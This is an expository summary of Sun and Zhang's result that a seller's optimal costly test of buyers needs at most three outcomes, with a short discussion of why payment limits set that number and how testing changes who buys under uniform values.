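Sun and Zhang prove that the best test never needs more than three results, however many values buyers can have. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the result would be if the buyer were lying. After the test, the seller decides whether to hand over the item and whether to charge nothing or the maximum. Each decision switches at some likelihood ratio, so the seller's payoff, as a function of this ratio, is made of three straight pieces. Subtracting a strictly convex cost of information makes each piece strictly concave, so the best test has at most one result on each piece.

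The number three comes from the limits on payments, which can't be negative or exceed a cap in their model. Without these limits, the seller's only real decision would be whether to sell, and two results would be enough. If he could also choose the quality after the test, he might need four. A modeller can find the number of results by counting the decisions that depend on the test and adding one. Sun and Zhang note that automated loan systems often sort applicants into approve, refer and decline, which is consistent with three results but doesn't test the theory.

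Investigating also changes who gets to buy. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller can't investigate, he sells only to buyers above one half. If he can, buyers with values near one half trade with a probability between 0 and 1, and the range of values affected is wider when the test is cheaper. The seller is never worse off, because he can always choose not to test. Some buyers below one half now get the item, which is a gain for society, but some buyers above one half no longer get it.
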